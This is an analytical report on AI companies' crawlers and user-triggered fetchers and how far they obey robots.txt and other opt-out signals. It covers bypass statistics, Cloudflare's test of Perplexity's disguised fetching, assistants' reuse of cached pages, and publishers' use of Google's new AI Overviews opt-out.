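A high share of requests for robots.txt would prove just as little about whether a crawler obeys it. On Liu and colleagues' closed sites, an obedient crawler's share is 100%, because robots.txt is the only file it may request. But in Cui and colleagues' log, ChatGPT-User fetched the forbidden page even though robots.txt made up 50% of its requests, more than 300 times ScalePost's figure.

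A more useful measure would be the share of a crawler's page loads that robots.txt disallowed. *State of the AI Bots* (2025), from TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to websites, reports that the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. These figures combine fetchers with training crawlers, so they cannot show whether training crawlers became less compliant.

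### Crawlers and copies that the logs miss

Any program can use another crawler's name. In the experiment with 130 bots, some violations attributed to normally obedient bots came from impostors using their names. An operator can make impostors easier to spot by publishing the network addresses its crawlers use. At the time of Liu and colleagues' test, OpenAI, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Common Crawl did this, but Anthropic and ByteDance did not. For crawlers without published addresses, the researchers checked online whether others had linked the same addresses to the same crawler. The evidence that ByteDance's Bytespider disobeyed robots.txt therefore rests on a weaker identification than the evidence that OpenAI's GPTBot obeyed it.

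Some sites have fared much worse than the test sites. The Engelberg Center, a research centre on innovation law and policy at New York University, surveyed institutions that keep collections online. Bots tended to arrive in swarms, and many institutions noticed the growth in traffic only when it knocked their collections offline. The survey found that robots.txt is not currently an effective way to prevent this. Some bots identified themselves but others tried to hide where they came from, so the institutions often could not tell who was responsible. GPTBot and ClaudeBot could still have obeyed robots.txt, because the traffic could have come from other crawlers. The test sites were also new and nearly empty, and a large archive of books or photographs has far more to attract a scraper.

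A developer can also buy text that somebody else collected. Webz.io, for example, sells web data and runs its own crawler, omgili. Liu and colleagues found a promise to obey robots.txt in its documentation, but Cui and colleagues, who list the crawler as Omgilibot, found none. Either way, a site owner can see Webz.io's visits in the site's log but not which customers train on the pages.

Undeclared crawlers are the hardest to study, but Seiden and colleagues found a way to detect some of them. They built 20 websites that showed each visiting program a different set of made-up details, such as a person's home town, and then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot consistently repeated details that only one visitor had received, its answers must have drawn on that visitor's copy. Many chatbots relied on programs that posed as ordinary browsers, some of which switched between several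 identities. Chatbots also often repeated text shown only to search engine crawlers. But the technique works on pages that a chatbot looks up to answer a question. Text taken by an undeclared training crawler would appear only in a later model's answers, and only if that model had memorised it.

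## Fetchers that act for a user and crawlers that hide their identity

Requests from user-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User grew more than fifteenfold over 2025, according to Cloudflare figures cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. OpenAI and Google hold that these fetchers need not follow robots.txt, so a site owner who finds one on a disallowed page does not necessarily have evidence of a broken promise.

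### The case for exempting fetchers

The companies' argument has three premises:

1. Robots.txt governs programs that visit pages automatically.
2. A fetcher visits a page only because a person asked.
3. A program that loads a page for a person does the job of a browser, and browsers have never had to read robots.txt.

If all three hold, a Disallow line has no more force over ChatGPT-User than over Chrome.

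The first premise is mostly right. RFC 9309 addresses automated clients and does not mention fetches that a user triggers. But it does not exempt them, and a program running on a company's servers could reasonably count as an automated client.

The second premise is true in a loose sense. In July 2025 ChatGPT-User's requests rose and fell in a daily cycle, which Cloudflare takes as a sign of regular use by people. But although someone who pastes a link into ChatGPT has chosen the page, ChatGPT chooses the pages when someone asks which pushchair to buy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites a measurement in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. OpenAI's business deals may also affect which pages ChatGPT chooses. According to TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), ChatGPT-User made 88% more requests per page to publishers with OpenAI licences than to other publishers in the second quarter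 of 2025, up from 10% more a quarter earlier. This is suggestive at best, because OpenAI may simply have signed deals with publishers that users were asking about more.

Publishers' strongest reply is to the third premise. A browser shows the person the page, with its advertisements and links, whereas a fetcher passes the page to a model and the person reads the model's answer. TollBit counted 135 real-time fetches for every visitor that AI applications sent to its customers' sites. A screen reader for blind people also stands between the page and the reader, so that can't be the whole objection. The bigger difference is that a browser fetches a page for one reader, while several AI companies reuse a copy fetched for one customer to answer others.

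*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) distinguishes user-delegated agents from service-operated agents, which the companies' argument treats as the same. A user-delegated agent fetches pages for a specific person and should inherit that person's rights, such as a subscription. A service-operated agent fetches pages for a service, such as an answer engine. The browser comparison fits when a subscriber sends an assistant to an article she has paid for, but much less well when an assistant gathers a dozen pages that nobody specifically requested. OpenAI's exemption covers both cases.

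### Where the operators stand

Until late 2025, OpenAI listed ChatGPT-User among the names that site owners could manage through robots.txt. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI removed the fetcher from that list on 9 December 2025 and added the exemption for user requests. A consultant, Pieter Serraris, spotted the edit. OpenAI's current documentation still includes the exemption. However, its help page for advertisers says that its crawlers respect robots.txt and that crawling "will stop immediately" if the file disallows it. The two statements are compatible only because OpenAI does not count ChatGPT-User's requests as crawling, which an advertiser could easily miss.

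Perplexity claims the same exemption for its fetcher, Perplexity-User, that Google claims for Google-Agent and its other fetchers. Anthropic, by contrast, clarified on 25 February 2026 that all three of its programs respect robots.txt, and its documentation in November still made no exception for user-initiated fetches. xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, has published no position.

These choices partly fit the cheap-talk argument, on which companies reinterpret a refusal once obeying it would seriously hurt them. ChatGPT-User made nearly three quarters of the user-triggered requests that Cloudflare saw in July 2025, so OpenAI had the most to lose from obeying refusals. But Anthropic's promise also puts it at a disadvantage. In TollBit's data for early 2026, 26% of North American websites disallowed Claude-User, and an assistant that stays off those sites has fewer sources than its competitors.

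### What assistants do with the file and the page

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* tested how the fetchers behave. Its researchers ran two websites and, between September and November 2026, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI questions about the pages. They tagged each page's address to show which service had received it, so they could identify visitors from the server logs even when a visitor gave a false name.

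Claude-User had requested a site's robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of the pages it loaded. It kept each copy of the file for 60 to 70 minutes, so it could take about an hour to pick up a new rule. The researchers saw no request for the file from ChatGPT-User and none that they could trace to xAI. They also checked ten consumer apps by hand. One requested the file before loading its first page, five did not, and the other four gave no clear result or never loaded a page.

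The researchers conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but the evidence is less direct than that. Their sites allowed every crawler everywhere, so no fetcher ever met a rule against it. In Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*, a smaller test, the site did include such a rule. The testers gave each of twelve assistants two secret addresses on one website, one open and one disallowed, and asked for a summary and a reference number printed on the page. Only ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity left the disallowed page alone. The other nine loaded it. This is how the two tests compare with the companies' positions:

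| Operator | Position on its fetcher | Requested robots.txt in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* | Left the disallowed page alone in Search Engine World's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Obeys robots.txt | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Rules "may not apply" | No | Yes |
| Perplexity | Claims the same exemption | Not in the main test | Yes |
| Google | Generally ignores robots.txt | Not in the main test | No |
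| xAI | None published | None traced to it | No |

The two results for OpenAI could be consistent if another OpenAI program reads robots.txt for the fetcher. When TollBit tested ChatGPT in 2025, it saw OAI-SearchBot request the file several times at moments unrelated to TollBit's questions. If ChatGPT uses that copy, ChatGPT-User could avoid a disallowed page without requesting the file itself. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that it works this way, though, and Search Engine World tried each page only once, so ChatGPT might have avoided the page for some other reason.

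Site owners can also send a Cache-Control header with a page. It states how long others may reuse the page, and the value "no-store" asks them not to store it. Like robots.txt, the header depends on the recipient's cooperation. The researchers put several codes on a page, asked an AI system about one code from one account, and later asked about another code from a different account. If the second answer was correct and the log contained no new request, the answer had to come from a stored copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused pages across accounts. OpenAI kept a page for about half an hour, and the other two could answer from an old version for a day or more. Google's API fetched the page again each time, although the researchers could run only a few checks.

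The researchers then served pages that differed only in their codes and their Cache-Control setting. OpenAI and xAI treated all 19 settings alike. Anthropic ignored the header until 15 October 2026, but from 17 October it fetched "no-store" pages again for every question while still reusing the others. Because the pages were otherwise the same, this is unusually clean evidence that an unenforced signal constrains a company. On public websites, however, only 42% of Claude's answers about "no-store" pages respected the header. The researchers do not know why Anthropic's behaviour changed.

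Stored copies make the logs weaker evidence for both sides, because one fetch can supply several answers. A publisher who counts fetches will undercount the answers that used a page, and a company's claim that each fetch serves one person's request describes only the first answer. After an owner adds a Disallow line, the old text may also keep appearing in answers for another day, though the researchers did not test this.

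None of the three services returned text from JSON-LD, a block of machine-readable description that websites put in a page's code and browsers never display. A licence or opt-out written there would probably never reach the model, although the fetching program could still read it. The services also ignored requests to slow down; none waited and tried again when the test server reported a temporary fault and asked visitors to wait ten seconds.

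### What TollBit's figures count

TollBit measures how often AI bots load pages that robots.txt disallows for them, using the websites of publishers that have signed up to its service. It counts every such request as a bypass, whatever the operator has promised, so a ChatGPT-User visit counts even though OpenAI claims an exemption. High bypass figures also help TollBit sell its paywall for bots. Its numbers also change meaning from one report to the next:

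| Period | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.3% | Requests by all AI bots |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% | Requests by all AI bots |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 30% | Scrapes by all AI bots |
| First half of 2026 | About 15% | Identified page fetchers on European sites |

The 13% and 30% figures are therefore for different quarters. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, which reports the 30%, also reports that for ChatGPT-User alone, 42% of scrapes in the fourth quarter of 2025 took content from sites that had explicitly blocked it. According to OpenAI's documentation, robots.txt still applied to the fetcher for the first 69 of that quarter's 92 days. Unless nearly all the bypasses came in the last 23 days, ChatGPT-User was loading disallowed pages before OpenAI withdrew its promise to follow robots.txt.

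None of these percentages is a rate of disobedience. Suppose d is the share of the pages a bot wants that are disallowed, and v is the share of those pages that it loads anyway. Then

bypass share = d × v / (1 − d + d × v)

A bot that wants 100 pages, 42 of them disallowed, and loads them all has a bypass share of 42%. Another bot also wants 100 pages, but 73 are disallowed, and it skips 53 of those. It loads 27 allowed pages and 20 disallowed ones, so its bypass share is 20 out of 47, or about 43%. The second bot obeyed nearly three quarters of the refusals it met and still scores slightly worse than a bot that obeyed none. (The 73 is not far-fetched, since 73% of a group of sites that TollBit tracked disallowed GPTBot in June 2025.)

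The rise from 13% to 30% could therefore come from more refusals as well as less obedience. A change in the mix of bots can explain only part of the rise. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell about 15%, while fetches rose about 33% and AI search indexing about 59%. Even if search crawlers had made every bypass in the second quarter and total traffic had not grown, their growth would have raised the share only to about 21%.

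In the 2026 figures reported by PPC Land, ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them in robots.txt. These shares allow a fairer comparison than raw counts, because a bot that few sites name has few rules to break. If two fetchers ignored robots.txt and visited the same sites, and 400 of those sites disallowed the first while 90 disallowed the second, TollBit would record bypasses on 400 sites for the first and 90 for the second, although they behaved identically. Claude-User, which only 9% of European sites disallow, would have a low raw count even if it ignored every robots.txt file.

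"Nearly half" is also a minimum for how often these bots would disregard a refusal, because on the other sites a bot may have obeyed or may have had no need to fetch a page. The 15% figure, as PPC Land reports it, is a share of fetchers, not of requests, so it does not show that bypassing halved after 2025.

TollBit found that bots scraped European sites more than North American ones, and ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as a North American site's. The European sample is small, at 456 of the report's 3,906 publishers, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping*. Cloudflare and the security company DataDome do not see the same regional gap in bot traffic, so the European results may partly reflect which publishers buy TollBit's product.

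### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

The best-documented accusation of disguise concerns Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine. Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and set their firewalls to block its two declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Cloudflare, 4 August 2025) describes how Cloudflare investigated.

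Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could discover publicly. It disallowed all crawlers in each site's robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared programs at the firewall. Its staff then asked Perplexity about the domains, and Perplexity gave detailed answers about their content.

Cloudflare reports that when the firewall refused the declared program, requests followed from a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. These requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and the addresses changed when the site refused them. Some of the visits skipped robots.txt. Cloudflare looked for the same pattern in its wider traffic and estimated 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared program. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised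 visits too, Perplexity answered from other websites, with less detail.

Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT as a control. ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare replaced the Disallow line with a block page, the fetcher stopped again, and Cloudflare saw no follow-up visits under another name. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the disguised program to the rules its customers use to block AI crawlers.

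Perplexity replied that its agents act only on users' specific requests and fetch only what those requests need. According to The Verge Today, it also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers for AI agents to control. Perplexity said it uses BrowserBase only occasionally. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* observes that Perplexity's public post recast the conduct as "AI browsing" for a user but did not dispute the core of the charge.

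The BrowserBase reply could invalidate Cloudflare's estimate of volume. If many firms rent browsers from the same company, their traffic may look alike, and Cloudflare may have counted other customers' requests as Perplexity's. The reply is a much weaker defense against the evidence from the test domains. Nobody else had a reason to visit those sites, and Perplexity repeated what was on them, so if a rented browser collected the pages, it did so for Perplexity.

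Perplexity's argument about user requests also addresses only half of the accusation. Cloudflare's staff had asked about those domains, so on Perplexity's reading it was free to disregard robots.txt. But the exemption doesn't explain why a program that a site had blocked at the firewall should return under a false name, which people don't usually do when a site blocks their browser.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells bot blocking and had begun letting websites ask AI companies for payment a month earlier. It does not report how many domains or questions it tested. Still, the design is sound, and Perplexity never offered another explanation of how it obtained the test pages. In a later test by Search Engine World, testers gave Perplexity a disallowed address, which received no visits under any name. That result would be expected if exposure had improved the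 company's conduct, but the test used a single page on a site without a firewall block, so it was much milder than Cloudflare's.

### Traffic with no name attached

The same tests show that assistants often disguise their identity. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question, using 7,774 IP addresses for 8,286 requests. To an ordinary site owner, these would have looked like visits from many different people. The researchers could attribute the requests to xAI only because they had put a tag in every URL. In Search Engine World's test, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi also posed as browsers, and Microsoft's Copilot received its page from Diffbot, a separate scraping company.

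Other programs identify themselves by a name that their operator has not documented. TollBit counted about 45 million requests from a program named "Google", which appeared when TollBit's staff used Gemini. Google's documentation did not list that name at the time, so a site owner who followed it would not have known to write a rule for the program.

Nobody has a reliable count of the undeclared traffic that ends up with AI companies. Akamai, which sells protection against bots, reports that scrapers built to evade detection generate nearly three times as much traffic as identifiable AI bots. Those scrapers may collect content for AI companies or for anyone else who wants it.

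Undeclared traffic also biases the bypass figures downward. TollBit identifies AI bots by the names they give, so a company that switched from a declared fetcher to a disguised one would lower its recorded bypasses. TollBit suspected Perplexity of something like this well before Cloudflare's test. MediaPost's *AI Scavengers* quotes its observation that sites which blocked Perplexity in late 2024 kept receiving visitors from it. In the second quarter of 2025, requests from Perplexity's declared programs fell by 19%, and TollBit again suggested that the company might be using outside scrapers or disguising its bots. Neither observation is conclusive, because Perplexity can link to a page it learned about elsewhere, and its declared requests may have fallen for other reasons.

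Cryptographic signatures would let honest operators prove which requests are theirs, and according to Cloudflare, ChatGPT's agent already signs its requests. But as Chowdhury acknowledges, a protocol cannot force a client to sign. Signatures help keep out undeclared crawlers only if the server refuses all unsigned requests, which would also block ordinary readers, whose browsers do not sign theirs.

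## Who opts out and what refusing costs them

An opt-out can affect a crawler only if a website publishes one, and most websites don't. Of the 3,445,751 sites that Lawenda reached in October 2026, 45,837 (1.3%) published an opt-out from AI training. A site counted if its robots.txt blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site, or if it carried a Content Signal, a noai tag, a TDMRep reservation or a written statement against training. Sites that only had a rule blocking all crawlers did not count, because that rule does not mention AI. Including them would raise the range of opt-out rates across the five countries from 0.70–3.82% to 1.19–4.03%.

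### Which sites refuse

Popular sites opt out far more often than ordinary ones. Lawenda found that sites on the Tranco list, a ranking of the web's most visited domains, opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out.

The gap also appears in the data that developers use. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited the domains behind three AI training datasets while restrictions were rising quickly, over 2023 and 2024. As Lawenda reports their results, 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text had restrictive robots.txt rules, against 3.4% of a random sample of domains from the same datasets. In the invented example of a developer who replaces two thirds of the refused pages from archives, a refusal rate of 26.5% would cost the developer 8.8% of the text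 from those large domains. At 3.4% the loss would be 1.1%. (Both figures assume that refusing domains hold as much text as the others in their group.)

News sites refuse most often. Lawenda cites a count by Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute, which found that 48% of the most used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. Lawenda also cites a 2026 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, which found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If crawlers obey, datasets lose a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation.

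Some refusals have also been temporary. Liu and colleagues followed 51,605 sites that stayed in the top 100,000 from October 2022 to October 2024. More than 10% added rules against AI crawlers, mostly in an early surge, but a few later removed them, probably because they had signed licensing deals.

All these counts depend on which sites researchers look at. Lists built from Common Crawl, like Lawenda's, miss many of the sites that refuse CCBot. In Lawenda's random sample of Slovak domains, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list for the same country. The other four countries' rates are probably too low as well, but their registries do not publish the domain lists needed for a similar check.

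### Opt-outs that platforms switch on

In the late summer of 2026, Shoptet, which hosts online shops in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary, began adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search but not AI training. Lawenda checked archived copies of the files for 25 Shoptet shops and found that 23 had gained the line between mid-August and mid-September. A trial shop that Lawenda opened in November came with those values already selected. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%.

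Opt-outs that owners have to switch on themselves remain rare:

| Vendor | Setting | Share of the vendor's sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
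| Squarespace (website builder) | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

An AI developer could argue that a line Shoptet wrote does not express a merchant's refusal, much as advertisers argued when Microsoft switched on Do Not Track for everyone. The merchants may never have seen the setting. Some might object to it, because a language model trained on its product descriptions is unlikely to do a small shop much harm. IdoSell's default is more questionable than Shoptet's because it blocks AI robots in general until a merchant allows them, and a merchant may well want AI assistants to find the shop.

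Merchants can change the setting, though, and only about 1% of Shoptet's shops carry a line that permits every use. This is weak evidence that the rest agree with the default, because few owners change a setting whichever way it starts. For the same reason, the fact that at least 98% of Cloudflare's customers have not switched on its managed file is weak evidence that they are content to let developers train on their pages. The default in robots.txt is permission, and if leaving Shoptet's setting unchanged does not count as refusal, it is hard to see why not writing a robots.txt rule should count as consent.

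A platform could record each customer's choice by asking them, as Cloudflare has done for new domains since July 2025, but this would reach fewer sites than a default setting would. It is still unclear whether European law treats a platform's default as the rightholder's reservation.

Defaults probably matter less on the whole web than the Czech and Slovak lists suggest. In Lawenda's random Slovak sample, files written for a single site produced 47% of opt-outs, and platform and hosting defaults produced 30%, compared with 71% on the Common Crawl list. Lawenda's check labelled 43% of the single-site files as generated. But Czech and Slovak text is scarcer than English, so one platform's decision could still remove a noticeable share of what is available to developers who want it.

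### Artists who did not know they could refuse

Many people who would like to opt out have never heard of the tools for doing so. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, many said they would like to use it against AI crawlers. Most of the artists did not trust AI companies to respect it, although most of the large companies' crawlers obeyed it on the researchers' test sites.

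Even an artist who knows about robots.txt can't use it to refuse if their site runs on a hosting service that neither lets customers edit the file nor offers a setting for it. Noai tags, which the art-sharing site DeviantArt proposed as an alternative, are rare outside the platforms that add them. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found them on 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

When few owners opt out, the rest therefore include some who do not mind and others who do not know about the opt-out, cannot edit the file or think that refusing is pointless. None of the studies separates these groups, but the survey shows that not opting out is a poor guide to what artists want.

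### Refusing training while courting search

Site owners who understand the difference between training and search tend to refuse only training. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 startups backed by the American investor Y Combinator. Eighteen of the sites (3.2%) blocked at least one training crawler, and 15 of those allowed every AI search crawler. Only three sites (0.5%) blocked a search crawler, and all three also blocked at least one training crawler.

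GPTBot's name also appears in 98 of the startups' files, but only 11 sites block it on any of the main pages the researchers checked, so at least 87 companies named GPTBot and allowed it on all of those pages. Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, so they have an interest in the subject, but their counts come from public files under rules they fixed in advance.

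Young software companies want to be found, and their websites are mostly marketing. News publishers have more to protect, but they face the same difference between AI training and AI search. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, describes training as "appropriation" and AI search as "retrieval + referral". On this account, a publisher that refuses training should lose nothing, while one that refuses search loses any readers that search would have sent.

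### Did newspapers lose readers by blocking?

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, found that refusing has a cost, although that account predicts none. They studied 30 large newspapers, roughly 80% of which refused an OpenAI crawler at some point. They used archived robots.txt files to find the week each of those papers first did so, then compared the newspapers' traffic before and after.

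Newspapers blocked at different times, starting in mid-2023, and the study relies on this. If one newspaper blocks in August and another in November, the second's traffic between those months shows how the first's would have changed without the block, provided that traffic to the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. Zhao and Berman averaged many such comparisons, a method called staggered difference-in-differences.

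The paper's estimates of the loss differ. Its abstract gives a fall of 23% in total traffic and 14% in visits by people, based on monthly data. The results section, which uses weekly data, gives a fall of only about 10% in total traffic.

Several checks support the finding that blocking reduced total traffic. Newspapers that blocked and those that blocked later had similar traffic trends before the block, and a fall in traffic did not make a newspaper more likely to block. When the researchers replaced the actual blocking dates with random ones, the estimated loss was close to zero. But after about 20 weeks, the effect of blocking could no longer be distinguished from zero.

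The loss of human readers is much less certain. Zhao and Berman estimated it from the browsing records of a panel of American households. In the weekly data, the estimated loss was again about 10%, with a margin of error from a 22% loss to a 2% gain. Across the 500 largest news sites in the panel, they found no significant effect for large, medium or small publishers.

It is also unclear how blocking a training crawler could drive readers away so fast. Zhao and Berman suggest that newspapers that blocked crawlers lost links in AI answers, or that people saw their names less often. But they also note that traffic from language models began to emerge only in late 2025, two years after most of these newspapers started blocking.

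Another possibility is that some of the missing visitors were crawlers. The total traffic figures come from SimilarWeb, which estimates website visits, and they may include automated ones. If bots that obeyed the new rules account for part of the fall, that part is evidence that robots.txt constrained them, and it did the newspapers no harm. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Meng Liu, 2026) summarises a later study by Yu-Kai Lin that better fits the distinction between search and training. In that study, news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler.

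### Google's four controls and their price

Refusing Google had an obvious downside. An AI Overview is an answer that Google generates and places above its search results, with links to some of the pages it drew on. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024, and by mid-2026 it appeared on about 43% of American searches. Two randomised experiments found that it cuts clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where it appears.

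Site owners have had four ways to refuse Google, which Meng Liu sets out with their costs:

| Control | Available | Keeps the site out of AI Overviews | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Googlebot, or tag pages "noindex" | Always | Yes | Pages drop out of search, or stay listed without a description |
| Tag pages to remove or shorten their text snippet | Always | Yes | Listings lose their description, which costs clicks |
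| Block Google-Extended in robots.txt | September 2023 | No, covers training only | None |
| Generative AI setting in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners | Everywhere from 31 August 2026, for some UK owners from 17 June | Yes | None, according to Google |

Until 2026, an owner could refuse training without losing anything, but could leave AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic. In Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska, who researches AI and the news industry at Columbia University, said that opting out of the overviews meant opting out of Google. An owner could remove the snippets instead, but that also meant losing traffic. According to the UK's competition regulator, news publishers received 45% less traffic when Google tried out a similar display in 2019. Only 0.2% of the listings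 that Meng Liu examined had no snippet.

Economists call such an arrangement a tie, in which a company supplies something essential to its partners only if they also accept a second deal they might have refused on its own. Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which publishes *Variety* and *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over this arrangement in 2025. A US court dismissed both suits in 2026, and the companies have appealed.

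### The UK order of June 2026

A regulator got Google to consider letting publishers opt out of its AI features, which lawsuits had not done. The Competition and Markets Authority had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of Google's AI features, and Google said almost immediately that it would explore an opt-out. The News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, welcomed the news but attributed it to sustained regulatory pressure.

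The final rules came on 3 June. Under the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI and explain clearly how it uses that content. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* also bars Google from penalising publishers that use the controls, for example by ranking them lower in ordinary search.

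Google announced its new setting the same day. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, sites that opt out receive no traffic from the AI features, and Google does not use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported that Google opened the setting to all websites worldwide on 31 August, although the British order did not require that.

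This is good evidence that enforcement changed Google's conduct. Publishers had complained for more than a year before the company offered a separate opt-out, and the timing closely follows the regulator's steps. The effort of building the control does not explain the delay. According to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*, the CMA took Google's progress by March as a sign that the work was unlikely to be onerous. The European Commission had also opened an investigation in December 2025, which may help explain why Google extended the setting beyond the UK.

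### Almost nobody left

Meng Liu, an economist at Washington University in St. Louis, then asked how many sites used the new setting. Only a site's owner can see whether it is on, so Liu infers opt-outs from search results. A site that has opted out should keep its rank in the ordinary results but disappear from the AI Overview's sources.

One small company's experience confirms that the opt-out works. Zyppy, which advises websites on search rankings, switched the setting on from 1 to 29 September 2026 and reported that its appearances in AI features fell by more than 99% within an hour. In Liu's data, Zyppy ranked in the top ten on 10 overview pages before the change, and Google cited it on 6 of them. During the opt-out, Zyppy ranked in the top ten on 7 overview pages and Google cited it on none of them, including one where it ranked first.

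For the test group, Liu chose the sites most likely to leave, about 22,000 sites whose robots.txt files already blocked at least one AI crawler. Some 14,600 of them blocked Google-Extended. The comparison group was about 180,000 sites that blocked no AI crawler. The study covers 129,057 search terms, each with two results pages from before 31 August and one from after.

Almost no sites left AI Overviews in the first week. A second data source lists each site's 50 most recent citations in AI Overviews. Of the 14,871 blockers with a full list, more than 99.5% were still gaining citations in the last two days of the records.

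The pattern had not changed by mid-November. Among sites that blocked Google-Extended and appeared on only one results page in a period, 62% to 64% went uncited before the change and 62% after it. Small sites often go uncited by chance, so it would be hard to see if a few had left the overviews. Among blockers that appeared on 20 or more pages, the uncited share was 1.3% and 0.4% in the two periods before the change, and 2.4% and 0.4% in the two after. The 2.4% was eight sites, six of which later returned to the overviews.

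Liu also tracked each site on the same search term and compared the change in its citations with the change for non-blockers on the same page. If blockers had left, their citation rate would have fallen relative to the others. Instead, Google cited Google-Extended blockers 1.10 percentage points more often after the change, from a starting rate of 43%. Their rate was already rising, and adjusting for that trend reduces the gain to 0.30 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.86 to 1.46.

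That margin gives a rough ceiling on how many sites could have left unnoticed. A site that leaves loses all its citations, so if 1% of the blockers left, the group's rate would fall by about 0.43 points. A fall of 0.86 points, the lowest figure in the range, would mean that about 2% of blockers had left, beyond whatever share of the other sites also left.

These estimates limit the weight of each domain because the ten largest hold 26% of the observations. With every observation weighted equally, the blockers' citation rate fell by 2.60 points, and Amazon, PubMed Central (a free archive of medical papers) and Reddit accounted for the fall. Amazon's rate on one set of search terms dropped from 60% to 25% in the first week and was back up to 37% in November, but a full opt-out would have taken it to zero. Citation rates also fell about as far for shopping sites that did not block Google-Extended,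 such as eBay and Home Depot, so a change in how Google picks its sources is the more likely cause.

Of 423 large blockers that Liu could track individually, Reuters was the only one whose citation rate fell to zero. Google cited Reuters on half of the pages where it ranked in September and on none of 108 in November, but its listings kept their snippets. That pattern fits the new setting, though Reuters has not said whether it used the setting. Penske Media had gone to court over the tie, and its sites had a citation rate of 38% before the change and 43% in the autumn.

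### What staying means

Taken at face value, the result means the tie to search listings did not keep most websites in AI Overviews. Sites that had refused to supply training data stayed even when leaving no longer affected their search listings, apparently because citations bring some clicks and model training brings none. Cohen and Davies, two competition scholars whom Meng Liu cites, had predicted that publishers would not use an opt-out.

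The choice of test group weakens that conclusion a little. About 9,200 of the 14,600 Google-Extended blockers have the rule through Cloudflare's managed file, which blocks a list of AI crawlers with one click, so their owners may never have thought about Google in particular. But the 3,014 publishers and news sites that wrote the rule themselves did not leave either. Their citation rate rose by 0.24 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

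Eleven weeks may also be too short a time to judge by, although many sites blocked GPTBot quickly. Liu looked at 93 much-cited sites that block GPTBot today and found that 57% to 60% of them had added the rule within 90 days of its becoming available in 2023, so a strong wish to leave AI Overviews should have begun to show. But blocking GPTBot carried almost no risk, while leaving AI Overviews puts traffic at risk that owners cannot measure well. "There's not enough data," said Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, who wanted to know how many clicks the AI features send, in Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*. Publishers also have to trust Google's assurance, backed by the CMA's rule, that leaving will not hurt their ranking.

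Another reading is that the tie harmed publishers but is not keeping in any who now want to leave. A single publisher gains almost nothing by leaving, because Google writes the overview from other sources. Suppose a group of searches would send 100 clicks to websites without an overview. The experiments suggest that about 60 remain with one. Researchers who ran such an experiment reported in ProMarket that citations in the overview supplied about 8% of all clicks, or about 5 of the 60. A publisher that leaves on its own gives up its share of those 5 without recovering any of the 40 lost clicks. Those would return only if so many sites left that Google could no longer write the overview. Each publisher can therefore prefer to stay even if publishers would be better off leaving together.

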